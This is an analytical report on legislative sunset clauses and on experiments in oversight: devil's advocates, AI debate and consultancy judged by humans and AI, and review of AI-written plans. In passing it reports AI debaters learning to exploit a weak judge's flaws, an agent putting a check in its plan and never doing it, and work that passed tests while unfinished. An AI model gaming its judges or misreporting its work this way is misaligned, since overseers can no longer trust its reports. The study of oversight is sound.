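The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 budget year began. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion of spending that Congress had approved for that year. Another 308 were due to expire before the year ended. Two years earlier, the office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* counted 1,264 expired authorisations and linked 491 of them to $516 billion. About half of those on the 2024 list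 had expired at least ten years before, the oldest in 1980.

House and Senate rules can block an appropriation that lacks a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived or suspended those rules. The overseeing committee can therefore let a programme's authorisation expire without cutting off its money, and the programme's supporters have no urgent need for a new law.

Some of the $494 billion is spending that has been examined. Many programmes have a permanent law behind them, so only the guidance on funding has expired. Appropriations committees also look at programmes when they decide how much to provide, but they can set this year's amount without asking whether a programme still works as its original supporters hoped. The figures show that Congress regularly misses these deadlines, but not how many of the programmes would have changed after a proper review.

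### States with and without sunset laws

Comparing states might show whether sunset laws make government work better. *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) found that states with these laws spent less, and attributed the difference to closer oversight, not to closing agencies. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all fifty states and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than other kinds of review did.

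Lower spending and fewer rules are improvements only if what the state cut was wasteful. Voters who want a smaller government may also elect legislators who pass sunset laws but would have cut budgets without them. For both reasons, these findings are weak evidence of whether legislators got better at telling good programmes from bad.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt used state data from 1963 to 2022 to estimate how sunset laws affect a state's whole economy. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, reports that adopting a sunset law raised a state's output per person by about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years. Texas has abolished fewer than one agency a year outright, and it is hard to see how changes that small could raise a state's output by a quarter. The estimate is much smaller when Jones and Quandt leave out states without a close match, and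 the estimated effect is negative for some groups of states.

The timing of the laws makes the comparison difficult. Most states that adopted a sunset law did so within six years of each other, leaving only 14 states without one by 1982. If the adopting states had done better for some other reason, such as the oil boom of the late 1970s, this could look like an effect of the laws in the study.

Since 1991, new agency rules in Tennessee have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* reports that the state's output per person rose about $3,000 above that of a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble Tennessee before the change. The institute campaigns for less regulation. Because this result comes from one state, anything else that helped Tennessee's economy after 1991 could also explain the gain. Results for New Hampshire and Utah,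 which also made rules expire, were inconclusive.

### Real reviews and automatic renewals

Alexander Hamilton expected repeated votes to expose bad policy. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and he argued in 1787 that the opposition would alert the public whenever the funding came up for renewal. The fight over Section 702 fits his prediction, but the hundreds of lapsed authorisations do not. Agencies can also learn how to survive a review. Quandt suggests this is why the first round of state reviews, which dealt with the easiest cases, seems to have achieved more than later ones. Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, concluded in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they might have repealed anyway.

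Staff with time set aside for the job seem to be one difference between reviews that could change a law and renewals that could not. Texas spreads its reviews over 12 years, so analysts can study an agency before its deadline. A legislature that let all its laws expire in the same year would have to renew most of them unread. Baugus and Bose note in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that legislative staff or state auditors usually do the reviews in other states too, at intervals of four to twelve years.

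Legislators also need information that they did not have when they last voted. For surveillance powers, much of this information is secret unless the government releases it, so an expiry date would work better with a duty to publish the relevant court orders and figures some months earlier. The people who run a programme usually hold most of the evidence about it and have little reason to volunteer the most damaging parts.

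The last condition is a default that hurts someone who can get a bill passed. An agency facing closure will press for a vote, and legislators can ask for changes in return. Nobody with such influence suffers when a spending authorisation lapses. The legislature must also be able to accept the default, or its threat to refuse renewal will not be believable. It could more easily accept a return to individual court orders for surveillance than the closure of a transport department.

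These conclusions rest on a few American cases that differ in many other ways. Congress may have fought harder over surveillance simply because voters care more about it than about most federal programmes.

### Lobbying, weak laws and lasting effects

A renewal date is also an opportunity for lobbyists. Suppose a tax break is worth $10 million a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's. A permanent tax break is then worth $200 million, and a five-year one about $45 million. The industry should be willing to spend less to get the temporary version, but legislators can ask for its support again every five years. Gersen accepts that a series of short deals may bring legislators more support than a single long deal.

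Repeated contact is supposed to keep lobbyists honest because legislators can punish those who mislead them. It probably improves the information legislators receive only where someone else, such as a staff analyst or a rival industry, can show that a lobbyist's earlier claims were false. Otherwise legislators have no means of recognising a misleading claim.

Expiry dates can also help weak laws to pass. *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013) lists reducing opposition from citizens among the reasons legislatures make laws temporary. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams include lower-quality law among the drawbacks. The usual reply is that legislators often act after a shock whatever the evidence, so without an expiry date the law would be permanent. Congress would probably have passed the PATRIOT Act without any expiry dates, in which case the dates gave it a chance to correct mistakes with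 little downside. This reply does not hold for a law that passes only because it is temporary. If legislators then renew such a law automatically, the clause has done harm, as the earlier calculation of its value showed.

Some effects of a temporary law remain after it expires. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams discuss a temporary smoking ban and include the cost of switching to the ban and back. A bar that builds an outdoor smoking area to comply cannot recover the money when the ban ends. Ending a surveillance power stops new collection, but officials cannot forget the messages they have already read. Expiry can still prevent further harm, but most of the protection has to come before legislators first vote on the law.

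## Experiments on devil's advocates and debate

If most of the protection against a bad law must come before the first vote, somebody has to argue against it by then. Institutions sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal regardless of personal opinion. Psychologists and management researchers have tested such critics in laboratories for decades. Computer scientists now run similar experiments, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do.

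### Critics and rival plans

Management experiments usually compare three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. Under consensus, members discuss a plan until they can all accept it. With a devil's advocate, someone criticises the plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members draw up a second plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three methods among fast-rising middle managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups, but their members were less willing to accept the result. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either of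 those two methods made better recommendations than their best individual member. Consensus groups did not clearly outperform even their average member.

"Better" is hard to define here because a case study about a company has no correct answer. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, judges rated each group's assumptions and plans. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated that experiment with a computer business game instead of the case study. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers were divided equally among the three methods and a control. Groups that debated two plans budgeted more for factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko treat this as better long-term planning, but they do not report which groups made more money, and a company can spend too much on factories. With only two groups of managers for each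 method, one unusual group could also have changed the result.

Participants in the business game preferred conflict to consensus, the opposite of what Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986. The damage conflict does to goodwill may therefore depend on the task.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments, mostly with students, favour the devil's advocate, while case and field studies, mostly with working managers, support dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans. The experiments are less realistic but provide better evidence, because a case study cannot show what the same company would have decided without the method. In one experiment, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made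 better choices than groups using dialectical inquiry.

A devil's advocate would also be easier for most approvers to arrange. A director can ask hard questions about a merger without being able to draft a rival proposal. But in most of these experiments, groups write their own strategy, whereas an approver receives one from someone else. The closest comparison is with the "expert approach", in which decision-makers work from staff experts' proposals. Valacich and Schwenk say past research found both methods better than this approach, but *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the earlier results as conflicting.

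A critic may be most useful when someone in the group knows something the others don't. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested groups whose members each held different facts and could find the best choice only by sharing what they knew. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the best choice is harder to see from what each member knows.

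### Sincere and assigned dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, has long argued that a person who really disagrees is more useful than one who plays the part. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), adapted from Nemeth's book, describes an experiment in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a case. Each read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were prepared in advance. Two of the three favoured a low award, as the participant did. The third either agreed with them, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere and assigned dissenters used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect came from whether the participant believed the dissenter was sincere.

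*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. By that measure, a sincere dissenter helped more than three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the others knew to believe the assigned position. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

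These experiments measure thoughts and ideas, not whether a group approved a bad proposal. Other studies measure decisions more directly. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave a hiring problem to 135 groups of three and found that real disagreement helped them choose well. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined the tendency to keep putting money into a failing choice, also in groups of three. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced that tendency in groups whose members had disagreed from the start. If the same holds for boards, appointing a devil's advocate works least well when everyone already agrees, which is when a chairman is most likely to consider it.

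An institution cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people who already do. Enron and Boeing had such people, but their objections never reached the approvers. Inviting them to speak would have taken little effort. The approvers might still have dismissed them, since even a sincere opponent can seem partisan. House Republicans, for example, could dismiss Democrats' objections to the AI clause on those grounds.

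### Debate and consultancy

Researchers usually compare AI debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

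In the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Many of their mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent who has read the same text can point out. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges that could not read the text. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

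In these experiments, debate mostly made up for judges' lack of access to the full text, and judges who could read all of it needed debate less. An approver may have the full document but lack the expertise to understand it, and it is less clear that hearing two experts argue would make up for that.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who lacked expertise. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

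The researchers recruited people online, told them not to look anything up, and kept 507 responses. Participants chose a statement, said how confident they were, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been developed.

| What participants did | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
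|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, 19 switched to the true statement and four switched to the false one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 80 who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Yet this second group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than among those who read debates.

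The difference between the two methods is less clear than the changes within each group. The debate group finished at 57.6% accuracy and the consultancy group at 48.8%, but that gap could easily be chance, and the debate group happened to start lower. Debate helped its readers, but more than two in five were still wrong afterwards, so it did not make them reliable judges.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants a related question, to see whether they had learned something general. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this result was not distinguishable from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people did about as well on the related question as on the debated one. But the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment is too small to show whether it did.

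#### Several judges

Afterwards, the researchers formed 72 sets of three participants who had read the same debate and worked out how each set would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of sets before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident participants raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of that rise came from the debate, not from voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading. If three such people made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting therefore added about four percentage points. Weighting by confidence added another three, or two sets out of 72.

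Discussion improved accuracy less than voting did. When participants discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A committee that wants independent opinions would do better to collect written votes before its members talk.

Confidence was still some guide to accuracy after a debate. Among people who read debates alone or before a discussion, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of the 28% whose confidence was at least 85. An institution could act on confident judgments and send the rest to someone with more expertise, if it has the capacity to review nearly three quarters of its cases a second time.

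### Debates about disputed claims

People may be harder to correct on a subject they care about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. Copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, cited sources in their arguments, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

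Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was large for people with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

Consultants did much of their damage by talking people out of correct answers. Mainstream participants abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. When the consultant argued for a false answer to mainstream participants who had started with the correct one, only 39.5% kept their answer.

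#### How often the adviser is wrong

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser, because anyone who always believed it would be right only half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead compares debate with a consultancy in which the system isn't forced to defend a false answer.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges were right in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% when it did not. The table applies these rates, and the 70.1% accuracy of debate, to 1,000 answers from a system that is right 90% of the time.

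| Decision | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges accept a wrong answer (100 wrong answers) | 63 | 30 |
| Judges refuse a right answer (900 right answers) | 145 | 269 |

Debate halves the number of wrong answers that judges accept but nearly doubles the number of right answers they refuse. On these figures, it is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as refusing a right one. This estimate assumes that debate works equally well for true and false answers and that judges ignore the system's track record. Real approvers would probably trust a system they knew to be right 90% of the time, so they would refuse fewer right answers but also catch fewer wrong ones. Still, an experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot show whether debate would help people who oversee a mostly reliable system.

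### AI systems as judges

An institution with too many documents for its staff might want an AI system to judge the debates. AI judges had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

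Most of these judges already knew many of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. To give some models more to learn, the researchers instructed them to hold a false belief about the subject. Those models may have kept that belief because they were following instructions, so their results are hard to interpret.

Adding judges helped little when they were copies of one model. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

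In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. However, the debates were about COVID-19, which is covered extensively in models' training data, and the advantage might disappear on a company's unpublished plan.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Carro and colleagues, cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the reviewer and the system under review, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger. In the paper's own experiments on code and logic, a critic brought little benefit when it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

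### From test questions to institutional approval

In all of these AI debates, one of two answers was true and one side had to defend it. But a plan may contain several faults or none, and the best course may be a third option that neither side mentions. If the plan is sound, a critic who has to attack it can only mislead the approver.

Both debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment were also copies of the same model. This did little harm because the researchers had already identified the true statement and told one copy to defend it. A critic reviewing a real plan has to find the fault itself. A coding agent that has never seen another team's network rules will not notice that a plan breaks them, and a copy with the same information is unlikely to notice either.

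The debates were at most 600 words long, counting both sides, so an approver could read one in a few minutes. This is an advantage when there are many plans to review. But the statements being debated were short too. Debaters discussing a 1,000-page bill would have to choose which clauses to cover, and any clause that neither side raised would go unexamined.

Participants had nothing to gain from either answer, whereas executives want their projects to go ahead and legislators face pressure from their parties. They might use a debate to find reasons for what they already want. They might also read more carefully, since they would have to answer for a mistake. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

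The AI debaters had not been trained to win these debates either. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. People who read many debates by the same trained system might face the same problem. An experiment with one debate per person would miss it.

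### What a trial with real plans would need

A useful trial would use plans of the kind an institution approves, some sound and some with faults that independent experts had confirmed. Some of the faults should depend on facts outside the plan, because a critic with the same information as the drafter is likely to miss those. The approvers should be people who approve such plans as part of their job, working with their usual time and responsibilities.

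Researchers would then assign reviews at random. Some approvers would see only the plan, and others would also see the drafter's defence of it or a critique from a copy of the drafting system, a different system, or a human expert who really doubted the plan. Critics could report that they had found nothing wrong. All the groups would need the same total time, because otherwise a critique might seem to help merely by making people spend longer on the plan.

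The trial would have to count refusals of sound plans as well as approvals of bad ones. It should also record why an approver missed a fault. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two causes: the check itself can let a false claim through, or the person can carry it out incorrectly. A better critic might fix the first problem, but the second calls for simpler checks or more time.

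The main difficulty would be getting enough reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faults caught from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 independent reviews of flawed plans in each group. If one plan in ten were flawed, as in the earlier example, each group would need about 1,600 reviews in total. Making half the plans flawed would cut this to 320, but approvers who keep finding faults will start to look for them, so the trial would overstate how carefully they normally read.

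## Experiments on the review of AI-generated plans

Researchers have run smaller experiments in which people review AI-written plans, sometimes with planted faults. These test whether people review a plan better when they have to answer questions about it, can edit it, or see its assumptions set out. Other experiments use a second AI system as the reviewer, which might do the work of a staff analyst.

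### Questions about a plan's assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people in Britain and the United States to review AI plans for five writing tasks and the draft based on each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted fault that carried over into the draft: a wrong step in the plan for analysing product reviews, a missing step in the plan for tidying up council minutes, and irrelevant steps in the plan for summarising a news article. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, rated the work again and wrote feedback. A review counted as accurate if the feedback identified the fault or correctly found none.

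One group picked a step and said what the AI system had assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group did neither.

People who answered the assumption questions were the least likely to accept flawed work, and Ghosh and colleagues call these questions the most effective method. But the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, which did worst. The difference from the control group could have been due to chance, so these results don't show that assumption questions work better than asking nothing.

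The experiment may have been too small to detect even a large improvement, which can require roughly 160 independent reviews per group. The assumption group produced only 135 reviews, from 45 people who each saw three flawed plans, and these were not independent because each person did three.

#### Why the adjusted results point the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between participants, such as their thinking style and experience with AI. In this model the assumption group was the least accurate:

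| Questions answered | Rank for accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy in the adjusted model | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both kinds | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| Neither | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The paper calls the two sets of results consistent, although the order of the groups is exactly reversed. Adjusting for individual differences should not do this, because the groups were similar at the start. The task results are reversed too, with people more accurate on the sound plans before adjustment but on the flawed ones in the model. Differences between people cannot explain that, because everyone did all five tasks.

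A coding mistake could explain both reversals. If the model predicted wrong judgments and the paper labelled them as accurate, the last column, whose order matches the unadjusted results, would give the true accuracy. This would also explain why open-minded people appear to do worse in the model. It fits one sentence in the paper, which states that the assumption questions made incorrect judgments less likely. However, the paper reports no such mistake, and its summary of the model describes the assumption group as the least accurate.

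The model's significance tests are also inconsistent. One gives a probability of 0.002 that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the assumption group and the control group. Another, which corrects for comparing several groups, gives 0.33, but correcting for all six possible comparisons should raise 0.002 to about 0.012 at most. Until somebody rechecks the data, it is unclear whether the assumption questions helped, hurt or made no difference.

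The two kinds of question also came with different amounts of help. GPT-4o, which wrote the plans, suggested possible assumptions behind each step, whereas the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. The assumption group may have done better because of these hints. In real use, a drafting system that missed an important fact would probably leave it out of its suggested assumptions as well.

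Interviews with another 12 people show how such questions might help. Five started with the draft and only four with the plan, but both kinds of question made people look at steps they had skipped. One participant did not know where to start checking until an assumption question pointed to a step that relied on information missing from the source document.

Reviewers were poor judges of which questions improved their accuracy. In the main experiment, the group that answered both kinds of questions rated them the most helpful but was not detectably more accurate than the other groups.

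### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

Letting people edit a plan is another way to make them examine it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan before the assistant acted, some could correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and three of its six plans were imperfect.

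Participants who could intervene corrected some of the faults, which improved the assistant's performance. But they were no better at judging which plans and results to trust. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them.

A faulty plan could look sound because of how the assistant worked. It could carry out only one action for each main step, so if a step contained two, it might skip one. The training materials explained this, but a step that combines two related actions still reads well. To notice the fault, a person had to consider how the assistant would carry out the step, as well as whether the plan made sense.

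The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, which would require comparing plausible plans with equally faulty ones that looked worse. All three imperfect plans were also for tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the faults from that of the tasks. The scoring was also strict, since anyone who trusted a plan with a single missing detail counted as trusting it wrongly.

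Taking part was more demanding and left people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse. An approver who can amend a document can therefore damage a good one, which can't happen when the only choices are to approve or reject it.

### Waypoint

Professional developers usually know more about the plans they approve, but they may not read them closely. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom described reviewing plans only shallowly. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another would read at most one page before accepting.

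Felder and colleagues built a program called Waypoint to make such plans easier to review. A Waypoint plan lists what the AI agent could not inspect and shows whether each assumption rests on the existing code, an outside source, a future test or nothing. It presents important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and each stage ends with tests that the finished work must pass. Technical details stay hidden until the reader opens them. Reviewers can comment on any passage or reject an assumption, but they do not have to confirm every assumption, because mandatory confirmation might become rubber-stamping.

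Sixteen developers then planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. Each used Waypoint for one feature and a coding agent's ordinary planning mode for the other. Half worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and half with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterwards, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| Measure | Ordinary planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
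| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
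| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

The review times include the time agents spent revising the plans. Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision under each method, so extra rounds do not explain why Waypoint took longer. Waypoint seems to have shifted their attention from the plan's layout to what the software should do and how to check it. But review remained selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer made no comment or request.

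#### Understanding what they had approved

After each task, the developers answered three questions from memory. Felder and colleagues report no significant difference in comprehension between the two methods, but they do not give the scores. Only one question was about the accepted plan, and the other two were about the existing program. With so few questions and only 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a real improvement.

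When asked directly, 15 of the 16 developers said that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Waypoint also made them more willing to approve the plan. If their understanding had not improved, that willingness could be dangerous when a plan is bad. The developers may have guessed that the researchers had built Waypoint, which could have led them to rate it more highly.

#### Whether agents did what reviewers asked

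Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests from the accepted plans to the finished work. One developer using Waypoint asked for deleted bookmarks to stay recoverable for 30 days, with the remaining time shown, and the agent built this. Another developer, using ordinary planning, asked the agent to compare the finished work with every original requirement. The agent included this step in the plan but never did it.

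Six of the seven requests that agents failed to carry out under ordinary planning concerned tests, final checks or staged delivery. Waypoint includes instructions for agents to run the tests in a plan and record the results, and these instructions may explain the difference better than the review does. The requests came from only 13 developers and differed in kind between the two methods, so Felder and colleagues treat the counts as descriptive.

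The study also cannot show whether Waypoint helps people refuse bad plans, because the researchers planted no faults. All 32 versions of the software passed their tests, as did another 16 that agents wrote without a plan. But the tests did not cover the parts that users see. One version passed even though the agent had stopped before building the web and mobile parts, so someone who approved it on the test results alone would have accepted unfinished work.

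Waypoint's own records have a similar gap. The plans contained 210 criteria for finished work, and agents marked 161 of these complete with evidence. The other 49 needed a person's judgment, but no person took part at that stage.

### Whether AI can be the staff analyst

An approver who cannot spend 18 minutes on every plan might have another AI system review each one first. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested AI reviewers on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. Like plans, these files are written in ordinary prose, and no automatic test can show whether they are right.

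Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about 446 proposed changes to public projects, and ran three AI reviewers on the same changes. The reviewers could read the whole project but not search the web. OpenCode, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised 3.9% of the human concerns. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 3.2%, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, raised 1.3%. Together the three raised 6.9%, so they mostly raised different concerns.

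Two human judges counted a match only if they could quote a passage in which the AI reviewer raised the same concern in the same direction. The AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers had missed. No second group of people did the same review, so it is unclear how many of the 1,912 concerns another person would have raised. The low scores show that the AI reviewers were poor substitutes for these particular people, but not that the AI reviews were worthless.

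Still, the AI reviewers missed concerns that mattered. The person proposing the change acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed and whose outcome is known. The reviewers raised only one of 146 complaints that a rule was too trivial to include. Yang and colleagues argue that AI reviewers do worst where a question calls for judgment and no outside fact can settle it. That fits the complaints about trivial rules, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers, who had the whole project to check against, raised none of the 38 concerns about files, commands and other things that had never existed in the project.

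Some AI reviews were confidently wrong. OpenCode praised one file for avoiding an old folder that did not exist, as a human reviewer had pointed out. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. Two AI reviewers said that Java 25 was the latest long-term support version of Java, and the paper calls this version invented. But Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the reviewers may have been judging an older file by later facts.

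#### A much higher score from the same model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better in Lee, Szegda and colleagues' *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026). Four versions of an AI reviewer, which used this model with different instructions, examined 72 projects by statistics students. They raised 32% to 36% of the issues in the human reviews, which combined comments from about five students and the instructor. Each AI reviewer could make at most 15 points, so it could not raise its score by listing every possible fault.

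Since the same model scored 3.2% in the other study, most of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the scoring. Lee and colleagues had an AI system count two comments as a match if they raised substantially the same concern. When the researchers checked its matches, they judged 75% clearly right, about 7% wrong and the rest disputable. Counting only the clear matches would lower the overlap to roughly 24% to 27%, still far above 3.2%. Lee and colleagues also asked their AI reviewers specifically to list each project's weaknesses, whereas Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review function.

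Human and AI reviewers found different problems. The AI reviewers could run the students' code, and they reported errors that the human reviews had missed, such as a disease model that counted recoveries instead of new infections. The AI version without special instructions made six or seven major criticisms per project that no person had made. Of the 271 human criticisms that all four AI versions missed, 156 concerned a weak argument or a misread result.

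Extra instructions changed which faults the AI reviewers looked for, but had no detectable effect on how many of the issues humans had raised they also found. A version given a checklist and notes from the course criticised about 13 of 16 projects from one term for not comparing their results with a simpler model, a criticism the version without extra instructions never made. A checklist may therefore help an approver who already knows which kind of fault to worry about.

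These differences make AI review more useful as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it, but someone still has to decide which of the extra criticisms are right. Lee and colleagues describe the technical criticisms as plausible but verified only selected cases. Newer models may do better. The developers who tried Waypoint were already using successors to two of the models in these tests.

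#### How much an AI reviewer checks

An AI reviewer may be able to find an error but miss it by not checking. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with one AI model that reviewed AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions stated the drafting system's error rate and the cost of checks and missed errors. When the stated error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

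The reviewer could find these errors, but the false rate made checking seem a waste of time. Lijo explains this with a model of how long a reviewer should spend checking. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes 600. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is five minutes divided by the 590 minutes an early repair saves.

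If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. A reviewer who mistakenly thinks the rate is 1% will check each draft for less than a minute, and about 8.5% will go out with an error. The second reviewer seems to save 12 minutes per draft, but each draft takes about 34 minutes more once the time later spent on missed errors is included.

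In this model, a better drafter makes a well-informed reviewer faster but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, unless the drafts become good enough not to need checking. The AI reviewer changed its behavior more abruptly than the model predicts. It tended to check either everything or nothing, and it switched close to the point where checking became worthwhile.

An institution could tell an AI reviewer to check every figure, whatever the drafter's record. Relying on that record would save effort, but to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, the institution would first have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. This was one experiment with one model, and the errors were figures that the reviewer could compare with a source. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI reviewer would notice something missing from a plan.

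#### Working for the approver

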